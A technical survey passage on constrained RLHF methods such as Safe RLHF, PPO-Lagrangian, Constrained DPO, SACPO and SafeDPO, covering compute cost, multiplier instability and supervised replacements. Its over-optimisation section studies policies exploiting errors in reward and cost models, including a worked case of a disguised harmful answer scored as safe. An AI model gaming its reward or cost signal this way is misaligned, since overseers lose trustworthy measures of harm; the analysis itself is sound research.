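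Generating many responses together is more efficient, because each time the GPU reads the weights, it produces a token for every response in the batch. But the GPU must also read a cache of earlier results for each response, and this cache grows with every token. The benefit also shrinks as responses finish, because each read of the weights then produces fewer tokens.

The last few responses in a batch can take up most of the sampling time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a batch from Llama 3.1 8B in which half the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds, so three quarters of the sampling time went on the final 1% of responses. Standard PPO can't begin its update until the last response is complete. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that in a larger system, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the sampling phase.

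### Sampling's share of training time

*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generating responses took more than 68.4% of the running time for PPO with a policy, a critic, a reward model and a reference model. This is the closest measurement to Safe RLHF's setting.

Most other recent measurements of sampling time come from training models to reason, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) timed GRPO on Qwen3-32B over 60 steps. Sampling took 49% of the time when prompt and response lengths followed ordinary traffic to a commercial service, and 58% when the responses contained long reasoning. Two papers measured smaller Qwen2.5 models. *EfficientRollout* reports that sampling took an average of 64.3% of the time over 20 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model,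 and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The share rises with response length. *SortedRL* reports that it can be 70% when responses can reach 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same maximum length. Above 32,000 tokens, the share passed 95%. These figures do not apply to Safe RLHF, which capped its sequences at 512 tokens.

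The share of time spent on sampling also depends on how much training developers do with each batch. *REVO* (2026) shows this for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's assessment of the small model's own responses. Sampling took about 70% of the time with one update per batch and 32% with ten, although it was no faster. Each step took longer when batches were reused, but 50 of these steps gave a better model in about 5.5 hours than 200 ordinary steps did in about 10 hours. PPO's clip allows limited reuse of this kind.

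The direct way to reduce computation is to sample fewer responses. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), sampling time grew in proportion to the number of responses once batches were large enough. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) spread the sampling over 64 GPUs, but differences in running time still came from sampling, because the update took roughly 104 to 115 seconds per step for every method.

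These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much time the constraint adds. Suppose sampling takes 68% of an ordinary PPO step, and scoring and updating take the other 32%. With the constraint, five networks instead of three process each finished response, and three instead of two are trained. If all the networks are the same size, the work outside sampling grows by between a half and two thirds, so the whole step probably takes about 16% to 21% longer, provided the GPUs have room for the extra networks. The constraint also raises the memory requirement by half.

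### The cost of tuning

The adaptive method takes a fifth more time per run, which is a small increase if it avoids even one rerun. Dai and colleagues trained seven models to test seven fixed weights. The adaptive method needs only one run if its own settings work the first time, but they may not. Between the first and second rounds, the researchers lowered the starting multiplier from 1 to 0.5 and raised its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04, and in the third round they returned the starting value to 1. Each such choice could require its own trial runs.

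Moskovitz and colleagues give a better idea of what tuning requires. They trained GPT-2 to reply in everyday conversations, using one automatic score for wording and another for intent. According to a separate automatic measure, raising either score improved the replies up to a point and then made them worse. The researchers therefore used constraints to hold each score near its most useful level.

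The researchers used 10 preliminary runs to find those levels and allowed the same number for choosing the fixed weights in ordinary PPO. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU, so ten preliminary runs and a final one would take 88 to 110 hours. They also tried a version that searched for the right levels during training. It ran for twice as many steps and took about 20 hours, but it replaced all 11 runs and still performed well.

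That saving depends on cheap evaluation, because the search repeatedly checked the quality of the replies during training. These checks are cheap with an automatic measure but expensive with human judges. Developers who set a limit on harm may not need such a search, since they choose the limit themselves, but they still have to find settings that keep the multiplier stable.

### Checking the running-time claims

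The best-known comparison of hours per training run is in Huang and colleagues' paper on computing λ before training. They report that each 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours to train on one A6000, a GPU with 48 GB of memory. They compare this with Moskovitz and colleagues' 20 hours per run on a more powerful A100, and conclude that their own methods reduce running time by at least 25%.

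The 20-hour figure is the wrong one to compare because it applies only to the runs that searched for the constraint levels. The standard constrained runs took 8 to 10 hours, less than Huang and colleagues' own 15. They trained a smaller model, GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the model that Huang and colleagues trained. The two studies also used different data, GPUs and training methods, so the comparison can't show which approach is faster.

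Huang and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF, since Dai and colleagues published neither a running time nor the hardware they used. Huang and colleagues multiplied the 20 hours by 2 to 3 to allow for Safe RLHF's larger dataset. Starting from 8 to 10 hours would give 16 to 30 hours, but that range is no more reliable, because it doesn't account for the much larger model or the number of GPUs. The true figure could be well above or below either range.

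The 15-hour figure is also specific to training with rank-8 adapters and a DPO-style loss. Huang and colleagues don't say whether it includes the time spent sampling and scoring 128,000 responses to find λ, a step that one-shot methods still need. If their approach is faster than Safe RLHF, much of the gain could come from using adapters and dropping PPO. Isolating the effect of computing λ in advance would require training with PPO twice, once with λ fixed at the computed value and once with λ adapting.

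Huang and colleagues also argue that primal-dual algorithms must solve a whole training problem for each update of the multiplier λ, and must generate a large batch of responses to evaluate that update. The first point is fair for the DPO-style method of Liu, Zheng and Sun, which in principle trains a policy for each value of λ it tries, but not for Safe RLHF, which changes λ after a small policy update. Safe RLHF does need fresh responses, but PPO would have generated them anyway.

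Hardware reports support the more modest claim that methods without reinforcement learning can run on much less equipment. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, found that one GPU with 96 GB was enough to train Alpaca-7B with either of their two constrained methods. That is consistent with the memory totals, though full training at 16 bytes per parameter would need 126 GB, which implies that they saved some memory. Their approach also requires training a separate policy for helpfulness alone before the constrained policy, which adds computing that the number of GPUs doesn't reflect.

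## Where the instability comes from

Critics say training often doesn't end with a good model, which makes the extra memory and labelling harder to justify. "Unstable" covers several different faults. The policy and the multiplier can circle the solution without reaching it. A small change in the multiplier can reverse the policy's behaviour. The multiplier can respond to late or noisy measurements of cost. The policy can also exploit errors in the reward and cost models, which happens in ordinary RLHF too.

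### Cycling between the policy and the multiplier

Mathematically, the primal-dual method is a game in which the policy update raises the Lagrangian and the multiplier update lowers it. In the simplest game of this type, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. Let x stand for how far the cost is above the limit, and y for how far the multiplier is above its right value. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

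x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

A positive x raises y, just as a broken limit raises λ, and a positive y then lowers x. When we square the two new values and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore moves the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the pair makes a full turn around the solution in about 63 steps and ends up 37% further away than it started. With smaller steps, the pair still spirals outward, but more slowly.

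The outcome is a little better if y's update uses the new value of x, because the pair then circles without drifting outwards. But Dai and colleagues write both of Safe RLHF's updates using the old policy and multiplier, as in the simultaneous version.

The average over training behaves much better than the final step. If the pair starts at x = 1 and y = 0, its average over the first full turn is within 0.06 of the solution, because points on opposite sides cancel. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this distinction in constrained reinforcement learning. Standard theory guarantees that the averages converge under suitable conditions, but it doesn't guarantee this for the last iterate, which is the policy that developers deploy. Deploying the average isn't simple, because averaging the weights of several neural networks doesn't average their behaviour.

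The main example in *ReLOAD* is a simulated two-legged walker that has to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Its learning curve looks smooth when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the walker swings between walking normally, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which meets it. Training often ends at one of these extremes. *ReLOAD* addresses this with optimistic updates, a kind of predictive correction that Li and colleagues also use.

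The same behaviour occurs in other control tasks. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pronounced oscillations both with a single multiplier and with a network that sets a different multiplier for each situation.

### How the KL penalty damps the cycle

Li and colleagues use a many-dimensional version of the xy game to argue that constrained RLHF may not settle either. However, the game leaves out the KL penalty. A simple stand-in for it is an extra term βx²/2, which pulls x towards zero. The first update becomes

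x_new = x − η(βx + y)

and the second stays the same. The squared distance now changes by a factor of 1 − ηβ + η² per step. This is a long-run rate, as the distance can rise on some steps and fall on others, and it holds for β below 2. The cycle dies out when β exceeds η.

| β, with η = 0.1 | Factor per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.05 | 1.005 | Spirals outwards more slowly |
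| 0.1 | 1.000 | Keeps circling |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | Distance halves about every 34 steps |

If the two players use different step sizes, the factor is 1 − η_x(β − η_y), so the multiplier's step size η_y has to be smaller than β. Reducing η_y is therefore a direct way to stop the cycle.

Li and colleagues recognise that the KL penalty gives the problem curvature on the policy's side, but point out that the Lagrangian is still linear in λ, so a standard theorem that requires curvature on both sides doesn't apply. The game with βx²/2 is also linear in y, yet it converges if the multiplier moves slowly enough. Constrained RLHF may or may not converge, then, even though the theorem doesn't apply. The xy game can't be used to decide which, because it has no curvature on either side.

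The argument about neural networks is stronger. The KL penalty adds curvature to the objective when training can adjust the probability of every response directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and the objective isn't concave in those weights. The guarantee for averages and the damping calculation are then no longer justified. The damping may still work in practice, especially close to a solution, but this doesn't follow from the equations.

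The walker task is also an imperfect guide to language models. It has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so it resembles the plain xy game more closely than constrained RLHF does.

### Sensitivity to the multiplier

In the earlier example with two responses, the full answer had r = 2 and c = 1, the refusal had r = 0 and c = −1, and the right multiplier λ was 1. For any KL coefficient β, the best policy gives the full answer with probability σ((2 − 2λ)/β). The earlier table used β = 1, but Safe RLHF uses 0.1, and at that value small errors in λ change this probability far more.

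| λ | Probability of full answer, β = 1 | Probability of full answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

With β = 0.1, moving λ from 0.9 to 1.1 takes the policy from mostly answering to mostly refusing, and its expected cost falls from 0.76 to −0.76. With β = 1, the same change in the policy would require moving λ from 0 to 2.

In general, raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies the probability of each response by about 1 − δ(c − E[c])/β, so high-cost responses become rarer and low-cost ones more common. The expected cost therefore falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises, where Var(c) is the variance of the costs of different responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example, the variance at λ = 1 is 1, so the rate is 1 when β = 1 and 10 when β = 0.1.

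With no KL penalty, the policy jumps from always answering when λ is below 1 to always refusing when λ is above 1. At exactly 1 the two responses are equally good, so finding the right λ isn't enough to find the right policy. *ReLOAD* calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy". A problem with a single fixed reward always has a best policy without randomness, but a constrained problem may need a policy that mixes actions at random. The walker has the same difficulty, since walking and lying down are each best for some multiplier, but the limit requires something in between.

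Sensitivity and cycling turn out to be closely connected. Suppose gradient steps train the two-response policy through its log-odds, while λ moves at a learning rate α. Near the solution, the cycle dies out only if

α · Var(c)/β < 1

For the example to settle, the multiplier's learning rate times the policy's sensitivity must be below 1. With the settings from Safe RLHF's first round, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the product is 0.1, so it settles. Multiplying all the scores by 5 gives the full answer r = 10 and c = 5. The right λ is still 1, but the variance is 25 and the product is 2.5, so the cycle grows. Settings that work with one cost model can therefore fail with another just because its scores are more spread out.

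Scores on that larger scale are normal. Wei and colleagues used the published cost model from Safe RLHF's first round, and one of their trained models had an average cost of about −10. We can't infer from that average how much the cost varies between responses to the same prompt, and the variation could be small if a model refuses a given request every time. Real prompts also differ in the value of λ at which the best response changes from an answer to a refusal, so the average over thousands of prompts changes more smoothly than in the two-response example. Still, weakening the KL penalty to gain helpfulness makes λ harder to set and the cycle harder to damp.

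### Late and noisy cost measurements

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the usual multiplier update as what control engineers call integral control, which means that λ reflects the accumulated total of past violations. In the paper's simulated robot task, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as is typical of integral control. λ was highest when the cost had just come back to the limit, so it kept pushing the cost down after the violation had ended.

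With Safe RLHF's first-round settings, an accumulated penalty falls slowly. If the average cost is 2 points over the limit for 20 updates, λ rises from 1 to about 1.65. If the cost then returns exactly to the limit, λ stays at 1.65. For λ to get back to 1, the cost has to stay 2 points below the limit for about another 20 updates, and during that time the policy is more cautious than it needs to be.

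This delay is part of the basic method, and the way developers measure cost can add to it. Suppose individual costs have a standard deviation of 5 and each batch contains 64 responses. The batch average then has a standard error of about 0.6, enough to push λ the wrong way when the true cost is near the limit. A moving average that gives the newest batch a weight of 10% cuts the error to about 0.14. But if the true cost drops suddenly from 2 points over the limit to 2 points under, the moving average stays above the limit for six more updates, and λ keeps rising. Dai and colleagues don't give the weight for Safe RLHF's moving average.

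The clearest report of a multiplier lagging in a language model comes from a replication. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reimplements the constrained method that Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested on GPT-2. That method limits how high a reward score may go, rather than limiting harm, but it uses the same kind of multiplier. The original version kept each multiplier between −1 and 1 with a tanh function, which flattens near both ends. In the replication, multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy met the constraint and low for too long after the policy violated it. The paper attributes this lag to the tanh function and to large batches, which left few training steps for the multipliers to adjust. The researchers replaced the tanh function with a cut-off at −1 and 1.

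The change helps because a high multiplier can fall faster with a cut-off than with tanh. With tanh, training adjusts a hidden number u and uses tanh(u) as the multiplier. If u has climbed to 3, the multiplier is 0.995, and lowering u by 0.1 per update takes 25 updates to bring the multiplier down to 0.5. With a cut-off, training lowers the multiplier itself by 0.1 per update, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 in five updates.

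A multiplier can also adapt so slowly that training ends before it reaches the right value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy breaks its constraints if λ reacts too slowly. This may explain a result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which ran Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B with five cost limits. The final model met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Stricter limits generally need a larger λ, so a slow multiplier would miss them first. The paper's own method met all five, so the limits were achievable, but it used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and aimed below the limit to leave a safety margin. The paper ran each setting only once, so chance could also explain the two misses.

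Updating the multiplier faster can make training less stable, since it raises the product of learning rate and sensitivity. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training language models to test other models, warns that a badly chosen learning rate for the multiplier makes it oscillate severely and destabilises training.

### Errors that the policy exploits

The discussion so far assumes that the scores are right, but reward and cost models only approximate human judgment. Training favours responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. This leads to reward over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving and then falls.

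Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied over-optimisation without paying for continual human ratings, by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the data used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, and the policy trains against a proxy, so researchers can compare the policy's gold and proxy scores at any point (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation throughout, although larger proxies and more training data reduced it.

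Moskovitz and colleagues extended this to rewards made of several scores. When they trained GPT-2 on the wording score or the intent score alone, without a KL penalty, the replies eventually got worse. They call the value of a score at which replies start to get worse its proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination of them differed from their separate proxy points. Developers who find a safe level for each score separately may therefore set both levels wrong.

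Researchers have tried several ways of using proxy points as constraints. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each score reaches at least its proxy point. Once a score is high enough, its multiplier can fall to zero, which simplifies training, but the score may then rise past its proxy point as the policy optimizes the other score. In another version, each score must equal its proxy point, so the multipliers stay active throughout training and can lower a score as well as raise it. Dai, Chen and colleagues chose this second version for their replication because it had performed best.

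So a constraint can protect against over-optimisation as well as cause problems, but the replication shows that this protection is limited. It used Alpaca-7B as the policy, a gold model with 8 billion parameters, and proxies with between 774 million and 2.7 billion. The constraint held the proxy score near the chosen level, but the gold score kept changing. The same value of a learned score can correspond to good responses at one stage of training and worse ones later.

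The same researchers traced the problem to unfamiliar responses. They called a response supported if every token in it was reasonably likely under a model of the proxy's training data, and unsupported otherwise. They then paired responses generated during PPO training with responses from the original model, and measured how often the proxy and gold models ranked a pair the same way. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones, where chance would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the policy moved towards the responses that the proxy scored least accurately.

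Another experiment used ordinary PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of humans. After 79 steps, the trained model won 50.8% of comparisons with the original model. After 158 steps, it won only 46.8%, even though its reward score had kept rising. This run didn't use a multiplier, so a multiplier can't have caused the decline.

An error in the cost model also affects the multiplier, which depends on the cost score. Suppose the earlier example had a third response, a disguised harmful answer with r = 2 and a true cost of 1 that the cost model scores as −1. If the reference model chooses each of the three responses equally often, with β = 1 and λ = 0, the policy gives each harmful answer 47% of the time and refuses 6% of the time. The measured cost is −0.06, which is within the limit of 0, so λ stays at zero. The true cost is 0.87, but a plot of λ and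 measured cost from this run would look stable.

Later work suggests that no current training method avoids this problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and similar methods also get worse as the policy moves further from the reference model, even though they train no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each new round helps less. Safe RLHF's three rounds of relabelling therefore offer some protection.

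### PPO's own settings

Constrained RLHF also inherits any problems that PPO has on its own. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared learning rates for PPO on summarisation and dialogue. The rate mattered, and PPO seemed somewhat more sensitive to it than the paper's alternative method. But the default rate in a popular software library worked well in every case, so most users would never notice this mild sensitivity.

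Other settings can make training fail outright. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with clipped updates and no critic. When the KL penalty was weak or absent, rewards rose sharply early in training, responses grew longer, and clipping limited more of the updates. In tests of data reuse, dividing one large batch among as many as eight updates did not cause collapse on its own, but going over the same samples about eight times made training unstable. Developers who reuse samples to save computing therefore give up some stability.

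*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failure in the advantage estimates. PPO has a setting, also written λ, that controls how much those estimates rely on the critic. At a setting of 1, where they rely on it least, the estimated returns grew exponentially from about step 100 during training on four hard mathematics problems, even though the actual reward was −0.5 at every step. Values slightly below 1 avoided the problem.

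Some failures are ordinary engineering faults. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies three ways PPO repeatedly failed on small models: the adapters silently stopped receiving gradients, so the model didn't learn; the ratio between new and old token probabilities overflowed the 16-bit number format; and the policy collapsed while pursuing reward. A developer who sees only that a constrained run failed could easily blame the multiplier for any of these faults.

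### What published training curves show

Few published curves cover the original use, limiting harm in a chatbot, and they are mostly reassuring. Dai and colleagues plot λ and the cost for only the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds, and describe λ falling once the model meets the limit. The plot shows a moving average of the cost, which would hide quick swings. Wei and colleagues, who use a DPO-style update instead of PPO, show λ rising while the cost is over the limit and falling afterwards. Their run started from an already trained policy and lasted only 20 steps, so it may have been too short for a cycle to appear.

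Related uses show clearer signs of instability. In *DiveR-CT* (2024), which trains a language model to test other models for safety, the cost and the multiplier repeatedly rise and fall, with the multiplier slightly behind. Integral control predicts this lag. In the replication by Dai, Chen and colleagues, constrained PPO had the most erratic response lengths of the methods they compared. They attribute this to the Lagrangian approach but don't report a run with frozen multipliers, which would have tested that explanation.

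The changes in Safe RLHF's settings are weaker evidence of instability than they might seem. Besides changing the limit and the multiplier's settings between rounds, Dai and colleagues reduced the weight on the supervised loss from 8 to 2 and then to 1, doubled the number of batches per update after the first round, and stopped reducing the learning rate during training. So one set of values didn't serve for all three rounds. But each round also had a new starting model, new prompts and new score models, so retuning would have been sensible even if every run had gone smoothly.

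Among the sources of instability, over-optimisation has the strongest evidence in language models. Several groups have reproduced it with different reward models and training methods. It can ruin a model even when every training curve looks normal. It is also the source least related to the constraint, so removing the multiplier won't fix it.

Constrained training most likely fails to settle because of the feedback loop between the policy and the multiplier λ, which slow measurement and a weak KL penalty make worse. The evidence for this is strong in simulated control but much more limited in language models. Cycling and lag are also hard to tell apart because λ trails the constraint cost in both cases.

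Two checks that take little compute can help developers tell whether the loop between the policy and the multiplier λ is causing the swings. The first is to freeze λ partway through an unstable run. If the swings continue, the cause is PPO or the score models. If they stop, developers can start updating λ again with a learning rate four times as high. In the simple game, this makes each cycle about half as long, so a similar change in the real run would suggest that the loop is the cause.

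## Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised preference losses

One response to PPO's cost and instability is to replace it with DPO, which needs no critics or newly generated responses and trains on a fixed set of stored preference pairs. Liu and colleagues say that a constraint adds to PPO's difficulties, but they didn't test this because they downloaded a trained Safe RLHF model instead of training one themselves.

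DPO can't be applied directly because it would need pairs ranked by r − λc, which annotators don't provide. Researchers have found several ways around this, which they call "RL-free", but most still train the policy more than once.

### Relabelling the pairs for each multiplier

Constrained DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the reward and cost models and uses them to relabel the pairs. The two models score every stored response once, and the method then repeats three steps:

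1. Compute r − λc for both responses in each pair, and mark the higher one as preferred.
2. Train the policy with DPO on the relabelled pairs.
3. Sample responses from the trained policy, average their costs, and adjust λ accordingly.

Changing λ changes which response is preferred in only some of the pairs. A response that is both more helpful and safer stays preferred at every λ. If the more helpful response scores *a* points higher on reward but also *b* points higher on cost, the preference flips when λ passes *a*/*b*. In the earlier two-response example, the full answer scores 2 points higher on both reward and cost, so the preference flips at λ = 1.

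Liu and colleagues prove that DPO on the relabelled pairs gives the best policy for that λ, provided there are enough pairs and the labels are drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a response that scores 0.2 points higher than the other should be labelled as preferred 55% of the time, and one that scores 5 points higher should be preferred 99% of the time. To save computation, their implementation always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so it treats both preferences as certain.

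This shortcut matters because the DPO loss on a certain win keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses, so there is no best gap and β no longer determines how far the policy should move. In the two-response example, a fully trained policy would always answer at λ = 0.9 and always refuse at λ = 1.1, as if there were no KL penalty. In real data, the preferred response flips at different values of λ for different pairs, which makes the change more gradual. *Suan* (2026) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that keeps the gap from growing without bound.

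The policy and λ are still updated in a loop, but the loop is more stable than in PPO-Lagrangian. Each λ update uses a policy already trained for the current λ, so λ follows the slope of the dual function, which is convex, and the policy and λ can't cycle around each other. λ can still overshoot. With exact training, an update near the solution multiplies the error in λ by 1 − α·Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance in cost among responses to the same prompt. λ therefore settles only if α·Var(c)/β is below 2. With Liu and colleagues' settings, α = 0.04 and β = 0.1, the variance would have to be below 5. In the run they plot, λ settled at about 0.4.

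Constrained DPO trains a policy for each λ, keeps them all, and returns the most helpful one that meets the limit, so the result doesn't depend on when training stops.

Liu and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, which they had fine-tuned on the BeaverTails data, and trained adapters on 15,000 pairs with a limit of 0. They then scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, using the same reward and cost models that had relabelled the pairs.

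| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The model with λ = 0.4 has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1, but its harm is just under the limit, while Beaver-v1's is far below it. The λ = 1 model is a closer match, with 2.5 points more reward and 2.2 points more cost. Even that gain in reward may not come from the method, because Beaver-v1 started from an older model, LLaMA-7B.

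If the costs of the λ = 0.4 model follow a bell curve, about 49% of its responses score as harmful, even though the average cost meets the limit. In one of the paper's samples, this model gives directions for smuggling goods across a border. The λ = 1 model answers the same prompt with advice on permits and customs declarations.

### Aligning for one goal at a time

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) avoids combined rankings. Its method, SACPO, trains the policy first on helpfulness, then on safety with the result, π_r, as the new reference model.

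The closed-form optimum shows why two steps can do the work of one. The exponential of a difference splits into two factors:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λc(x, y)/β) ∝ π_r(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/(β/λ))

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every response". The first two terms on the left are the best policy for helpfulness alone. What remains has the form of an ordinary RLHF optimum, with π_r as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. The second step is therefore DPO on safety pairs, with the loss

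−log σ( (β/λ)·log(π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ)·log(π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x)) )

where y_s is the safer response and y_u the more harmful one.

In the two-response example with β = 1, the first step sets the odds of the full answer over the refusal at 7.39 to 1. With λ = 1, the second step multiplies the full answer's weight by e^(−1) and the refusal's by e, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. Solving for both goals at once gave the same policy earlier. The factors can be applied in either order, and each further goal adds another step.

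SACPO needs no reward model, cost model or newly generated responses. Its two datasets don't have to share prompts. They don't need to contain pairs either, because SACPO can use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Wachi and colleagues contrast this flexibility with Constrained DPO, which has to compare both reward and cost on the same pairs.

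However, SACPO doesn't find λ. The theory gives only an upper bound, which is the drop in the objective from switching to a very cautious policy, divided by how far that policy's cost is below the limit. If the cautious policy in the example always refuses, the objective falls from 1.00 to −0.69 and the cost is 1 point below the limit, so the right λ lies between 0 and 1.69. To compute this bound for a real model, developers would already have to know the best constrained policy. Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on how far SACPO can fall short, but Wei and colleagues point out that these depend on the gap between the chosen λ and the right one.

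The equivalence also assumes that the first step is exact. If that step learns r + e instead of r, where e is an error that varies between responses, the second step produces the best policy for r + e − λc, which still contains the whole error. Suppose the first step in the example gives the full answer 95% of the time instead of 88%, so the odds of a full answer are 19 to 1. After the second step they are still 2.6 to 1, so the policy answers in full 72% of the time, and its expected cost is 0.44 instead of 0. A method that measured this excess cost would raise λ from 1 to about 1.47 to correct it, but SACPO doesn't measure it.

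Helpfulness training may also teach the policy a kind of harmful answer that is missing from the safety data, in which case the second loss does not directly discourage it.

Wachi and colleagues propose adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by averaging the weights of the reward-aligned model and the final one. Each mixture is a new model that needs no further training, but it still has to be tested for harmfulness. In their experiments on Alpaca-7B, SACPO was more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF. The released model used β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so λ = 4.

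### Reordering pairs by safety label

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires every response to be safe, the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up. It leaves the reward of safe responses unchanged and sets the reward of unsafe ones to minus infinity. The closed-form policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability and divides all the probability among safe ones in proportion to π_ref·exp(r/β). This requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. In the two-response example, the policy always refuses, whereas the average limit allowed the full answer half the time.

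To see what this does to a pair of responses, replace minus infinity with a finite penalty C, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, do. The probability that a safe response beats an unsafe one is then

σ(r_safe − r_unsafe + C)

If the safe response is 2 points less helpful and C = 10, it still wins 99.97% of the time, and this rises to 100% as C grows. The safe response should therefore always come first, whatever the annotators thought of its helpfulness. When both responses are unsafe, both should have a probability of zero, so their order doesn't matter. SafeDPO turns this into a rule for editing the helpfulness data:

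| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard |

Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs completes the method, and Kim and colleagues prove that this loss matches the one for the strict problem. They also add an optional margin, Δ. Write u for β times the difference in log(π/π_ref) between the preferred response and the other one. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes

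−log σ(u − Δ)

Without a margin, the loss has little effect once u is large. Its slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only 0.007 at u = 5. With Δ = 10, the slope at u = 5 is 0.993, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum. At the optimum, u is already infinite for these pairs, so subtracting 10 makes no difference. The margin matters in practice because training stops long before reaching the optimum.

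Nguyen and colleagues derive the margin from the finite penalty, with Δ = C. Their formula is right, but the derivation assumes that the labels still reflect helpfulness. SafeDPO swaps some labels before applying the margin, so it counts safety twice. Nguyen and colleagues do the same in their own experiments, because a large C alone makes the gradients explode or vanish. When they trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with a related loss and penalties from 5 to 50, a penalty of 30 worked best, and harmlessness fell at penalties of 40 and above. So a larger margin doesn't always make a trained model safer, even if the theoretical optimum stays the same.

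SafeDPO removes more components than any of the other methods. It has no reward model, cost model, multiplier or second stage, and it uses a single yes-or-no safety label for each response. It therefore ignores degrees of harm. A slightly rude answer and instructions for making a weapon count the same, and developers can't set a limit between no harm and unrestricted harm. SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both stored responses are unsafe, so the model learns nothing from prompts that it probably needs to learn to refuse.

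Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the preferred answers in about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, then trained it with SafeDPO on the same pairs. For comparison, they trained a model with DPO on only the pairs whose preferred response was already safe. SafeDPO without a margin differs only by adding the swapped pairs, and they conclude that filtering alone isn't enough. They report that nearly 100% of SafeDPO's responses were safe, with "conservativeness" as the tradeoff. They tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, a wider range than most work on constrained RLHF covers.

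### Updating the multiplier from stored labels

PD-DPO, or primal-dual DPO, is the attempt by Wei and colleagues to adjust λ without a cost model or fresh responses. Like SACPO, it begins with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs, which produces π_r. The researchers then solve the closed-form optimum for the cost:

c(x, y) = (1/λ)·[r(x, y) − β·log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log Z_λ(x)]

Annotators did rank responses by harm, so this expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry model, where log Z_λ cancels. The reward is still unknown, but π_r supplies it, because the reward difference between two responses equals the difference in β·log(π_r/π_ref). Substituting this gives the loss

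−log σ( (β/λ)·[log(π_r(y_u|x)/π(y_u|x)) − log(π_r(y_s|x)/π(y_s|x))] )

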